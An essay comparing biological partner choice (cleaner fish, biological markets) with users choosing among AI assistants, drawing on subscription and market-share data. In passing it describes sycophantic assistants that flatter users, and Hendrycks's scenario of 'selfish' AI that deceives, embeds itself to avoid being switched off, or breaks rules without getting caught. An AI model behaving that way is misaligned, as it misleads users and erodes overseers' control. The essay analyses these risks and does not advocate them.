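# User Choice Among AI Assistants as a Selection Pressure for Trustworthy Behavior

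## How partner choice makes cooperation pay in nature

In biology, partner choice means choosing whom to deal with and leaving those who offer less. Biologists use it to explain why unrelated animals, plants and microbes often help one another, although each could gain in the short run by taking the benefit and giving nothing back. One of the best-studied cases involves a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*, and the fish that visit it, which biologists call its clients.

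A cleaner fish defends a small territory on the coral, called its cleaning station, where client fish come to have it eat the parasites on their skin and gills. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, reports that one cleaner can have more than 2,000 interactions in a day and may cut the density of parasites on its clients by a factor of four or five. Both sides gain, but the cleaner could gain more by eating the client's mucus, which it prefers to the parasites and which the client needs to stay healthy. Biologists call this cheating because the cleaner takes the benefit of the exchange while giving less than the client came for. The term implies nothing about what the fish intends. A few clients are predators that could eat the cleaner, but the rest have no way to exploit it.

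A bitten client's response depends on how far it roams. Resident species, which can reach only one cleaning station, often chase the cleaner. Species that range over several stations, which biologists call choosy clients, usually leave and visit another cleaner next time. Bshary and Schaffer (2002), in *Choosy reef fish select cleaner fish that provide high-quality service*, found that choosy clients switch when a cleaner ignores them and often return when it attends to them. Choosy clients also wait less than residents, get longer inspections, and suffer fewer bites.

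Cleaner fish may give choosy clients better service for reasons other than those clients' freedom to leave. Choosy clients are often bigger than residents, and bigger fish tend to carry more parasites, so a cleaner that simply went for the larger meal would also favor them. To separate the two explanations, Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, gave 12 cleaners two plexiglas plates with the same amount of prawn on each, and used levers to make each plate behave like one type of client. A cleaner that began with the "choosy" plate could eat there and then move on to the other. If it began with the "resident" plate, the experimenters pulled the choosy plate out of the tank. In the first session of five trials, the cleaners showed no significant preference. In the second, 10 of the 12 mostly went to the choosy plate first. The next day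 the experimenters swapped the plates' roles, and by the end of that day 11 of the 12 had adjusted to the swap. Bshary and Grutter concede that a very simple rule would produce this, something like "don't start with the plate you emptied last". That seems fine, since cleaners can respond to a client's ability to leave without understanding it.

Clients also watch one another's visits. On the reef, a client that has just seen a cleaner finish an interaction without conflict almost always invites an inspection, and one that has just seen a conflict is the least likely to. *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2006) tested clients' preferences in the laboratory by putting a client in the middle of a tank, behind one-way mirrors, with a cleaner on each side. One cleaner fed from a model fish smeared with prawn for about 250 seconds of a ten-minute trial.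 The other had a model with no food on it and spent about 20 seconds there. Clients spent significantly more than half their time beside the cleaner that fed longer, in 2002 and again in 2003, with 14 clients each year (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). The samples are small, and *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* points out that the second cleaner was a neutral stranger rather than a known cheat, so the clients may have liked good service or may just have avoided a fish that might bite.

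The experiment on cleaners again used plates, each with two fish flakes and two pieces of prawn, which cleaners prefer. Eating prawn stood for biting the client and made the plate disappear. For 12 control cleaners, eating prawn from the first plate removed only that plate. For the other 12 it also removed the second plate, as if a bystander had seen the bite and left. A cleaner in this group got the most food, five items instead of three, by eating both flakes from the first plate, leaving the prawn and moving on. Over 20 rounds, these cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 rounds, against 1.5 in the control group. So the risk of losing the next client made cleaners feed against their preference more often, though the typical cleaner still ate prawn from the first plate in most rounds.

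### Choosing a partner and controlling one

Older theory did not include the option of leaving a partner. It started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can give up an amount *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. In a single round, each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*, so a pair can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. Against a partner that stops helping once the other cheats, a player who always cooperates can expect to earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), while one who cheats gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating earns more if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. Axelrod and Hamilton made this reasoning famous in 1981.

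Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, use the term "partner control models without outside options" for models in which two players have to deal with each other and each keeps the other in line by rewarding or punishing. They mainly criticize the evidence for these models. Several well-known animal examples, including blood-sharing vampire bats and coalitions of male baboons, have since been questioned, and Noë dates the first convincing one to 2008. Hammerstein and Noë don't offer partner choice as a replacement, though. Walking away hurts the partner left behind in much the same way as retaliation does, so a model with choice includes a form of control and adds the search for a better partner.

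The best response to a cheat depends on how easily you can find another partner. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, explain this by opportunity cost: while you withhold help to reform a bad partner, you forgo what a good one would have given you. It is therefore better to leave when there are many alternatives, and to look after your own reputation so that good partners will choose you. Sanctions are the only option when there are few. They tested the idea with 519 people in the US and 520 in Japan, who played a trust game in which players could punish. In both countries, people who believed that others around them can easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. A cue about switching within the game made no such difference, although the players noticed it. The result is therefore a correlation between how people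 see their social world and how they play, and does not show that easier switching causes better behavior.

### Supply, demand and sanctions

Noë and Hammerstein described partner choice in economic terms in two papers, published in 1994 and 1995. A biological market is a setting in which members of one group choose among competing members of another that offer something they need. The terms of exchange depend on which group is scarce. In an experiment by Fruteau and colleagues, described by Hammerstein and Noë, a low-ranking female in a group of wild vervet monkeys was made the only one who could provide food. The others groomed her a good deal, but the grooming fell significantly when the experimenters created a second provider. Male long-tailed macaques groom females before mating, and groom for longer when more adult males are nearby. A cleaner fish has a monopoly over its resident clients,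 so it can serve them badly. The theory predicts the direction in which terms move but not the exact exchange rate, which Noë acknowledges nobody knows how to predict.

Other species lack the contracts and courts that support human trade, so an exchange between them lasts only if each party's self-interest sustains it. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for example, feeds luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from animals below. A bacterium could cheat by taking the food and staying dark. A young squid admits only a few bacteria, through defenses that the luminous species, *Vibrio fischeri*, seems to withstand better than others do. It then admits no more, and every day it expels 90–95% of the population. The squid also senses the light and eliminates bacteria that stay dark, by a mechanism biologists do not fully understand.

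Hammerstein and Noë treat sanctions, in which a large host gets rid of small partners that do not deliver, as a special form of partner choice. Soya beans, for example, depend on root bacteria for nitrogen. When experimenters kept the bacteria in an atmosphere without nitrogen, so that they had none to deliver, the plants cut off their resources. Yucca plants abort flowers in which a pollinating moth has laid too many eggs. Hammerstein and Noë doubt that this began as a sanction, because the first yucca to do it would have gained nothing from its effect on moth evolution. The plants probably already tended not to invest in damaged flowers. Even so, the abortions put moths under selection pressure not to lay too many eggs.

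### Competing to be chosen

If choosers take the best partner on offer, adequate service may not be enough. Roberts described the consequence in *Competitive altruism* (1998), using the title phrase to mean being more generous than rivals in order to be chosen as a partner.

The best-known test on people is Barclay and Willer (2007), *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. According to Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two adults could each donate 0 to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations and split them equally between the two. (Taken literally, this returns every donated dollar to its donor. Later authors treat the giving as costly, so the description probably compresses the rules.) A third player then joined one of the pair for another game. In the first condition, the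 third player knew nothing of the donations and was paired by chance. In the second, the third player knew the donations but was still paired by chance. In the third, the third player knew the donations and could choose a partner, and only then did donations rise. The second condition separates the effect of being observed from the effect of being observed by someone who can choose a partner.

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) did not find the same effect. Players invested about as much when others could only see them as when others could also choose them. The paper suggests this is because Barclay and Willer's chosen players received new money to play with, whereas its own entered a game in which the new partner might send them nothing. This explanation is sensible, but it was offered after the results were known. *Gossip and competitive altruism support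 cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) did find more cooperation when players could be picked for later partnerships.

The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues had either one or two chimpanzees offer a share of their grapes to another, who could accept only one offer. The chance that an animal's last offer in a session exceeded its first was 57% with a rival and 37% without one. But the total offered was no higher with a rival, because offers started lower. Rejection seems to have caused much of the increase within sessions, since the animals were more likely to raise an offer after a refusal than after an acceptance.

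Being the most generous is also relative, so competitors can improve their rank by lowering someone else's. *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013) predicts that competitors will sometimes help when nobody needs it, and sometimes attack or suppress the helpfulness of others.

### When the mechanism works and when it fails

The chooser needs several partners to choose from. The resident client has only one, and gets worse service as a result. Hammerstein and Noë report a similar result from a model of plants that trade carbon for phosphorus with fungi in their roots, where selection maintains the trade only if each trader faces enough competitors of its own kind.

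The chooser also has to observe the behavior, or something that reliably goes with it. The seminal fluid of male fruit flies contains a toxic protein that shortens the female's life but increases the number of her offspring that the male fathers. Females could in principle select for less toxic males by refusing to mate with the most toxic ones, but they cannot test the fluid before mating.

Switching partners must also be easy. For Noë, the obstacles are the time and energy spent searching, the risk of meeting a predator on the way, and the effort of assessing a stranger. If these keep both partners from leaving while the exchange still benefits them, the older models apply again and partner control takes over. *The presence of territorial damselfish predicts choosy client species richness* (2023) notes that third parties can be an obstacle too, since a predator or competitor living beside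 a good partner may keep visitors away. The chosen partner must also gain a real benefit from being chosen, or it has no reason to compete for selection. This may be why the two donation experiments disagree.

Easy switching also lets cheats leave. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheat that takes *b* from a trusting partner, loses that partner, and spends *T* rounds finding the next one averages *b*/(1 + *T*) per round, while a cooperator with a steady partner averages *b* − *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, the cheat does better whenever the search takes fewer than two rounds. So if victims are plentiful and word of cheating does not spread, easy switching favors cheats that keep moving. Cheats lose much of this advantage when bystanders watch and remember, or when cooperators are cautious. In the simulations of Hruschka and Henrich (2006), the successful strategies remember their partners,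 forgive some lapses, and refuse to cooperate with strangers once they have enough partners. This protects cooperators but makes it harder for a good newcomer to find partners.

Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, works out a less obvious cost. Suppose that a cooperative partner is at risk of dropping out through injury, say, or bankruptcy, and that by paying *a* you can raise its chance of staying from *w* to *w* + Δ*w*. If it drops out anyway, you find an equally good replacement with probability *f*. When nobody will ever know that you helped, helping pays only if

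(1 − *f*) · Δ*w* · (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

The easier the replacement, the less the old partner is worth saving. If instead the partner and the possible replacement both see what you do, and both treat a refusal to help as cheating, the condition becomes

[*f*(1 − *w* − Δ*w*) + *w* + Δ*w*] · (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*,

and now a higher *f* makes helping more worthwhile. Put in *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.3 and Δ*w* = 0.5. With no replacement available, unseen help is worth 1.43 and visible help 2.29. With an even chance of a replacement, unseen help falls to 0.71 and visible help rises to 2.57. If helping costs 1, the player without alternatives helps in either case, and the player with alternatives helps only in front of witnesses. Even the gain in visible help depends on the witnesses. With these numbers, they have to treat a refusal as cheating more than about 71% of the time, or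 choice lowers visible help as well. This is a model, but Barclay also cites experiments in which people were less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available.

### What choosers respond to

Partner choice favors whatever trait choosers respond to, so it spreads cooperation only when choosers respond to cooperation. In the lazuli bunting, a North American songbird, established males let only the dullest-looking younger males settle beside them, which are unlikely to attract the established males' own females. This selects for young males that stay dull.

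People choose partners partly for their willingness to cooperate and partly for what they can provide. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people chose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. They typically chose the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially if the wealth might not last. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023), 336 people in groups of eight differed in how much their contributions produced. Productive people ended up with one another, and unproductive people were left with the remaining partners.

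The client in the mirrored tank swam toward a cleaner that it had watched eating prawn off a model, so it was responding to the appearance of good service. On the reef, cleaners that appear to give good service usually do, though Bshary reported in 2002 that some biting cleaners use that appearance to exploit the clients that are watching.

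## The argument that user choice will breed trustworthy AI

People can switch between AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Some writers therefore expect competition for users to improve how assistants behave. An assistant that misled people or did careless work would lose users to its rivals, leaving its provider with less money for the next version. Over time, the surviving assistants would be more trustworthy, meaning honest, reliable and faithful to the user's interests, even when the user cannot check.

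This argument depends on six claims:

1. Several providers compete for the same users.
2. Users can leave one assistant for another without losing much.
3. Users can tell trustworthy behavior from an imitation of it.
4. Users prefer trustworthy behavior when they see it.
5. The people who use an assistant also decide which one to use and pay for.
6. Their decisions shape later models.

The argument needs all six, so it is only as strong as its weakest claim. Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose a provider gains *g* per user from a bad practice, such as skipping an expensive check and presenting the answer as certain. Each user is worth *V* to the provider in future income. A fraction *n* of users notice the practice, a fraction *m* of those mind it, and a fraction *d* of those leave. The practice then pays whenever

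*g* > *n* · *m* · *d* · *V*.

If 30% of users notice a bad practice, 80% of those mind and half of those leave, the provider loses 12% of what its users are worth. Even if everyone who minded left, it would lose only 24%. If nobody notices, it loses nothing, however easy switching is. A practice that users enjoy, as many people enjoy flattery, can even attract new customers. Noticing also takes effort, and careful users who help to drive out a bad practice benefit careless users too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes this problem in a formal model.

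The first claim is the easiest to support. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Google's Gemini for 25%. Smaller providers still attracted people for particular work. Anthropic's Claude had a 7% share overall but a third of coding tasks. In every comparison with a rival, people who used both ranked Claude as more trustworthy. These rankings reflect what users believed, which may differ from how the assistants behaved, but they show that a good reputation among people who know a product does not necessarily bring it a large market share.

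### Two versions of the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a short version of this argument in a March 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, which compares choosing a model with choosing a mate. A preference for unfaithful men can persist among women even if such men are bad for them, because their sons may also be unfaithful and have many children. Cowen sees nothing comparable among consumers, who buy the next model if the last one pleased them. Their money, their influence on other buyers and the infrastructure that grows up around a popular model all help it to "reproduce". He expects this to make models more useful but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts support. He considers the selection pressures on AI "relatively benign", except those from military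 buyers, who want models that are good at killing and extremely obedient, though he thinks the danger there comes from the people giving the orders.

Cowen is right that one route to bad partners, a harmful preference passed from mother to son, has no counterpart when people choose products. But a harmful preference can do damage without being inherited. Many people already like being told they are right, and under the process he describes, a model that tells them so will keep them as users. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) develops this concern. It starts from a similar premise, that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it the opposite of selfish, but warns that a submissive assistant will confirm unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions, and so make some users' thinking more extreme.

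The economic version of the argument is older and doesn't rely on biology. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard account of product safety. If customers prefer safer products and can learn how safe a product is, either before they buy it or from the harm it does afterwards, they will refuse dangerous products or pay less for them. A company that sells dangerous products will also lose reputation, and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if it cares only about profit.

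The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, doubted that this would be enough for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures may be irreversible. The harm may also fall on people who never chose the product. When a court buys software that estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial, its errors hurt the accused more than the buyer. A company that suddenly moved far ahead of its rivals might also gain more from undermining them than from pleasing customers.

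They also explain how having several providers, which the argument needs, can make products riskier. Suppose the first company to release a system earns the most. One company cuts its safety testing to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race at the others' expense. The others cut their testing to catch up, and they all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with riskier products. Askell and her co-authors say this happens only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they note that late entrants sometimes do better. Drug companies also value speed, yet they have not raced to the bottom in this way, probably because regulation, liability and customers make their failures expensive. In the inequality above, the race increases *g*, so users have to punish bad practices more heavily to have the same effect.

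### How well the biological terms fit

Cowen's talk of models that "reproduce" takes its terms from biology, and the terms of a biological market correspond to AI roughly as follows.

| Biological term | On the reef | Among AI assistants | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Cleaner fish and client | Provider and user | The model does the work, but the provider earns the money |
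| Commodity | Removal of parasites, in return for food | Useful and honest answers, in return for money, attention or data | The user may be unable to judge the answers |
| Choice | Visiting another cleaning station | Turning to another assistant | An employer or another business may choose for the user |
| Offspring | Young fish that resemble their parents | Later models | Engineers design them and can copy rivals |

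The last row has the biggest differences. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* points out that genetic variation arises at random, whereas engineers usually change a technology on purpose and the market then selects among the results. A provider can predict what will drive users away and remove it before anyone leaves, so user choice could improve AI much faster than natural selection changes a species. But the provider can also use this foresight to improve only what users notice.

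Deliberate design also makes it harder to tell what user choice has achieved. A new model may be more honest because dishonest ones lost customers, or because an engineer decided to change it. Separating these causes requires a comparison without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one. Agents built on language models answer arithmetic problems in a market, and a second condition keeps variation and inheritance but removes the incentives. The real market has no such control group, so an improvement in a new model is weak evidence that user choice caused it.

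Companies also borrow from one another. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this to horizontal transmission, in which organisms take on traits from others that are not their parents, as bacteria often do. They expect it to weaken natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. Borrowing could help or hurt trustworthy behavior. If one provider finds a way to make its model more honest, rivals can adopt it, and users benefit whichever assistant they use. But the first provider then gains less of an advantage from its work, and rivals can copy a popular flaw just as quickly.

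Finally, contracts, courts and regulators, which trade between species lacks, can deter misconduct that customers would miss. This helps users, but it means that good conduct in a regulated market may owe little to their choices. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, goes further and makes governance a condition of any lasting benefit. His model draws on biological markets and adds governance to the equations. In his simulations, well-governed exchange leads to stable coexistence, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination, restricted development, or a relationship that locks people in for little benefit. His equations assume that governance is stabilizing, so the simulations illustrate the idea more than they test it.

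### The case that competition favors selfish AI

The best-known opposing view comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and some win more customers. Hendrycks argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behavior and will do so in AI too.

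He calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system's intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and applies the word very broadly. It counts an AI as selfish for helping people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control.

Several of Hendrycks's examples concern customers. A product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful, and when people reward a model for answers they believe are right, they also reward false answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. An AI that is deeply embedded in a business is harder to switch off, so it tends to last longer than a replaceable one. A company may do better with an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" than with one that never breaks it, because the first agent has more options. Companies can also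 copy harmful features, and Hendrycks cites the rivals that imitated TikTok's addictive short videos.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data, and became more capable and harder to understand. Hendrycks concludes that competition has been wearing away safety. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it does not show that deceptive systems beat honest ones. Another of his examples supports the argument for user choice. Some websites required Microsoft's Internet Explorer and users could not remove it, but it gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and people left it for browsers such as Chrome. However, users could notice for themselves that the browser was slow, whereas they cannot notice a confident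 falsehood in the same way.

Hendrycks also doubts that cooperation between people and AI would last, because reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. He writes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, and that AIs far more capable than people would have as little reason to cooperate with humans. The same problem applies to partner choice, since a cleaner fish that did not need clients would not care if they left. Providers currently need customers' money, so the objection applies to a future in which AI systems control their own resources.

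### Breeding and running wild

In a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody decides what reproduces. People decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, a process Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They say that consumer preferences are the main selective pressure in a market. They agree that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, the result could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

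Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as an example of competition making a dangerous technology safer. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is public and investigators work out its cause, while bad advice from an assistant may harm one person in private, who never connects the harm with the advice. Aviation is also strictly regulated, which they credit alongside the market. They acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to foresee every way it can fail, and that engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks.

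The two sides partly disagree about what "selfish" means. In Hendrycks's sense, an assistant that wins users by flattering them is selfish because it spreads at their expense. For Boudry and Friederich, an AI agent is selfish only if its own survival is among its unconditional goals. They would not blame the flatterer, just as they would not accuse a cocker spaniel's genes of manipulating breeders with floppy ears. That seems right about motives, but it does not reassure the flattered user. Boudry and Friederich themselves caution that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs too.

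In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself. They think AI is closer to the second than Boudry and Friederich do. Many people can copy and modify openly available models, and even if a company selects for docility, the platforms that use its model may select for engagement, and markets may favor a quick release over safety. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still not blind. Medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people's separate, often unconscious choices. An AI tuned for engagement may do harm, he writes, but so do cigarettes, and both reflect the aims of the people who sell them.

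This is a good answer to the fear that AI is already evolving out of control. It does little to support the claim that user choice makes AI trustworthy, because tobacco companies' customers could also choose among brands. Boudry supports that claim more directly by arguing that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system does what people intend. He cites Will Rinehart's view that pressure to release new models has also led companies to build better alignment tools. If so, competition is helping, though a model can pass a company's tests and still mislead users in ways the tests do not cover.

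In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people will only be able to judge complex AI by its outward behavior. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich includes the less comforting example of potato breeders, who also selected plants without understanding how their traits arose. Some varieties became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on.

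## How easily users can leave an assistant

User choice can only discipline AI companies if people can switch assistants without losing much. Users of AI assistants are more like reef fish that can choose among several cleaner fish than like those that can reach only one. Several companies offer similar products, many of them have a free version, and opening a rival's website takes seconds. But people who could leave may still stay, and the best evidence on how often they switch comes from data on which assistants they pay for.

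### What card payments show

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracked US consumers' payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. The data cover 174 million people and 114 billion credit and debit card transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which makes it more likely that the data show that person's main card. This leaves 82 million people, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

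In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' products. 2.4% paid for OpenAI's and 0.5% for Anthropic's, and nearly all paying customers were on plans of $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of customers were still paying after a year, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases.

Egan and colleagues also modeled demand to find out why people who pay for one assistant often pay for another. The products might work well together, or the same people might like AI in general. In their estimates, people differ a lot in how much they value AI and much less in which provider they prefer. They are sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so they seem to have little loyalty that would stop them from leaving. However, the releases that prompt switching are mostly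 promoted for what the new model can do, and card records cannot show whether anyone left because an assistant misled them.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the company whose card data it uses, though he states that Fiserv did not direct the work. The paper also leaves out people who use free versions or whose employer pays. A customer who stops paying may have switched to a rival, moved to the free version of the same assistant, or given up on AI.

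*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. So only about a third of those who would change their plan or leave would switch to a competitor. The question was hypothetical and the sample small, but the results suggest that a low retention rate overstates how much business moves to better assistants.

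Low retention also affects a provider's incentives. In the inequality from the previous section, *d* is the fraction of users who leave among those who notice a bad practice and mind it, and *V* is what a user is worth in future income. Suppose customers pay $20 a month and leave at a constant rate. If 20% remain after a year, the average customer stays for about 8 months and pays $160. If 45% remain, the figures are about 15.5 months and $310. If 80% remained, they would be 54 months and almost $1,100. Easy switching raises *d* because users can leave over a bad practice, but it lowers *V* because a customer who will probably leave within the year anyway is worth less effort to keep. Similarly, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile only when the two players are likely enough to meet again.

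This calculation treats every departure as final, but some customers come back. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reports, based on card data from about 28 million US consumers, that former customers returned to Claude in record numbers in February 2026. A provider that expects people to return has more to lose from a bad reputation than the figures above imply.

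CBS News reports that the average paid subscription in data from the bank PNC lasts seven months, which PNC takes as a sign that many users find ongoing value. But seven months is close to the eight months calculated above for the provider with the worst retention, so the two sets of data may describe much the same behavior. Subscriptions of this length seem long compared with a one-month trial but short compared with other kinds of subscriptions.

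### Market shares

ChatGPT's share of the market has fallen, though the size of the drop depends on how users are counted. Shivam, in *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, reports estimates that the analytics firm Sensor Tower published in June 2026. ChatGPT's share of monthly users was 65.3% in December 2024 and 52.8% a year later. It fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026 and reached 46.4% in May. Over the last five of those months, however, ChatGPT's users rose from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion, while its rivals grew faster. The shares also appear to come from adding up every assistant's users, so a ChatGPT user who starts using Gemini as well is counted twice and lowers ChatGPT's share without leaving ChatGPT.

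Two later estimates use data from the web analytics firm Similarweb and give ChatGPT a larger market share. One, reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), counts browser visits. The other, by the marketing agency Graphite, also includes mobile apps. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives Graphite's overall result, and the Russian article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives the rivals' shares.

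| What the estimate counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Shivam |
| Browser visits | October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% | Infobae |
| Browser visits | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | Infobae |
| Browser and app visits | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* |

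These estimates can all be roughly right if ChatGPT's users open it much more often than Claude's and Gemini's users open theirs. Dividing Graphite's September visits by Sensor Tower's May users gives about 55 visits per user per month for ChatGPT, 21 for Claude and 6 for Gemini. These numbers are crude because the months and methods don't match, but the differences are large. Many of Gemini's users probably open it occasionally and do most of their work elsewhere. If so, ChatGPT's share of users is falling more because people are trying other assistants than because they are abandoning ChatGPT.

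### Using several assistants at once

Economists call using several competing services at once multihoming. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. Respondents came mostly from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, and about 80% used AI daily, so they are probably more willing than most people to try new tools. But PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms* also puts the average US user at two to three tools. Consumer Edge found that 31% to 48% of any AI brand's paying customers also used OpenAI.

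PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that most users appear to start with one platform and stop there. In its survey of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. These figures do not establish that conclusion. They add up to 161%, so at least three in ten respondents must have used more than one of these products, and the true figure could be twice that.

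Researchers also disagree about whether users switch assistants when a company releases a new model. A study at the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business used worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that one assistant took users from another. Egan and colleagues found more switching around launches, and paying customers became less likely to use more than one assistant as the products became more alike. Both could be true, since a free app costs nothing to add but a second subscription costs another $20 a month. A new model may lead people to install one more app while also moving their one paid subscription.

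Multihoming, or using more than one assistant, helps partner choice because people can put the same question to two assistants and already have a replacement if one disappoints. But it can also weaken the penalty for errors. Someone who catches ChatGPT in an error may take that kind of question to Claude and keep using ChatGPT for everything else, so ChatGPT's provider loses a few visits but keeps the customer. People who give each assistant different work also have fewer chances to compare them.

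### What holds users back

Awan and colleagues conclude from this multihoming that switching costs, meaning what a user loses in money, effort, habit or stored history by changing assistant, are negligible. I think that goes too far if "switching" means giving up a main assistant, because trying a second one is much easier. In their survey, only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users had switched from another main assistant, compared with 14 of the 45 Claude users.

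Habit is probably part of the reason. ChatGPT was the first AI assistant for 100 of those 139 people, and their average satisfaction with it was 4.16 out of 5. For the 39 who had started with another assistant, it was 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret the gap as an effect of getting used to one's first tool. The gap could also exist because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had already left, or because people who knew a rival judged ChatGPT more strictly. If the last explanation is right, comparison makes users more demanding, which would help partner choice.

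Users also build up things that are hard to move, such as saved conversations, files and customized assistants. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) describes Jim Arnold, who set up a Spanish tutor in ChatGPT that speaks slowly and pauses long enough for him to find the right word. Another assistant might be a better tutor, but he would have to repeat the setup. When he asked ChatGPT whether his subscription was worth keeping, it answered that he should keep it.

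Memory, which lets an assistant keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next, probably makes the assistant even harder to leave. It also makes the assistant more useful, and in the survey by Awan and colleagues, long-term memory was the second most requested feature, behind image and video generation. Importing the old assistant's memory into the new one would make switching easier, but it would not transfer customized tools or the user's practice in getting good answers.

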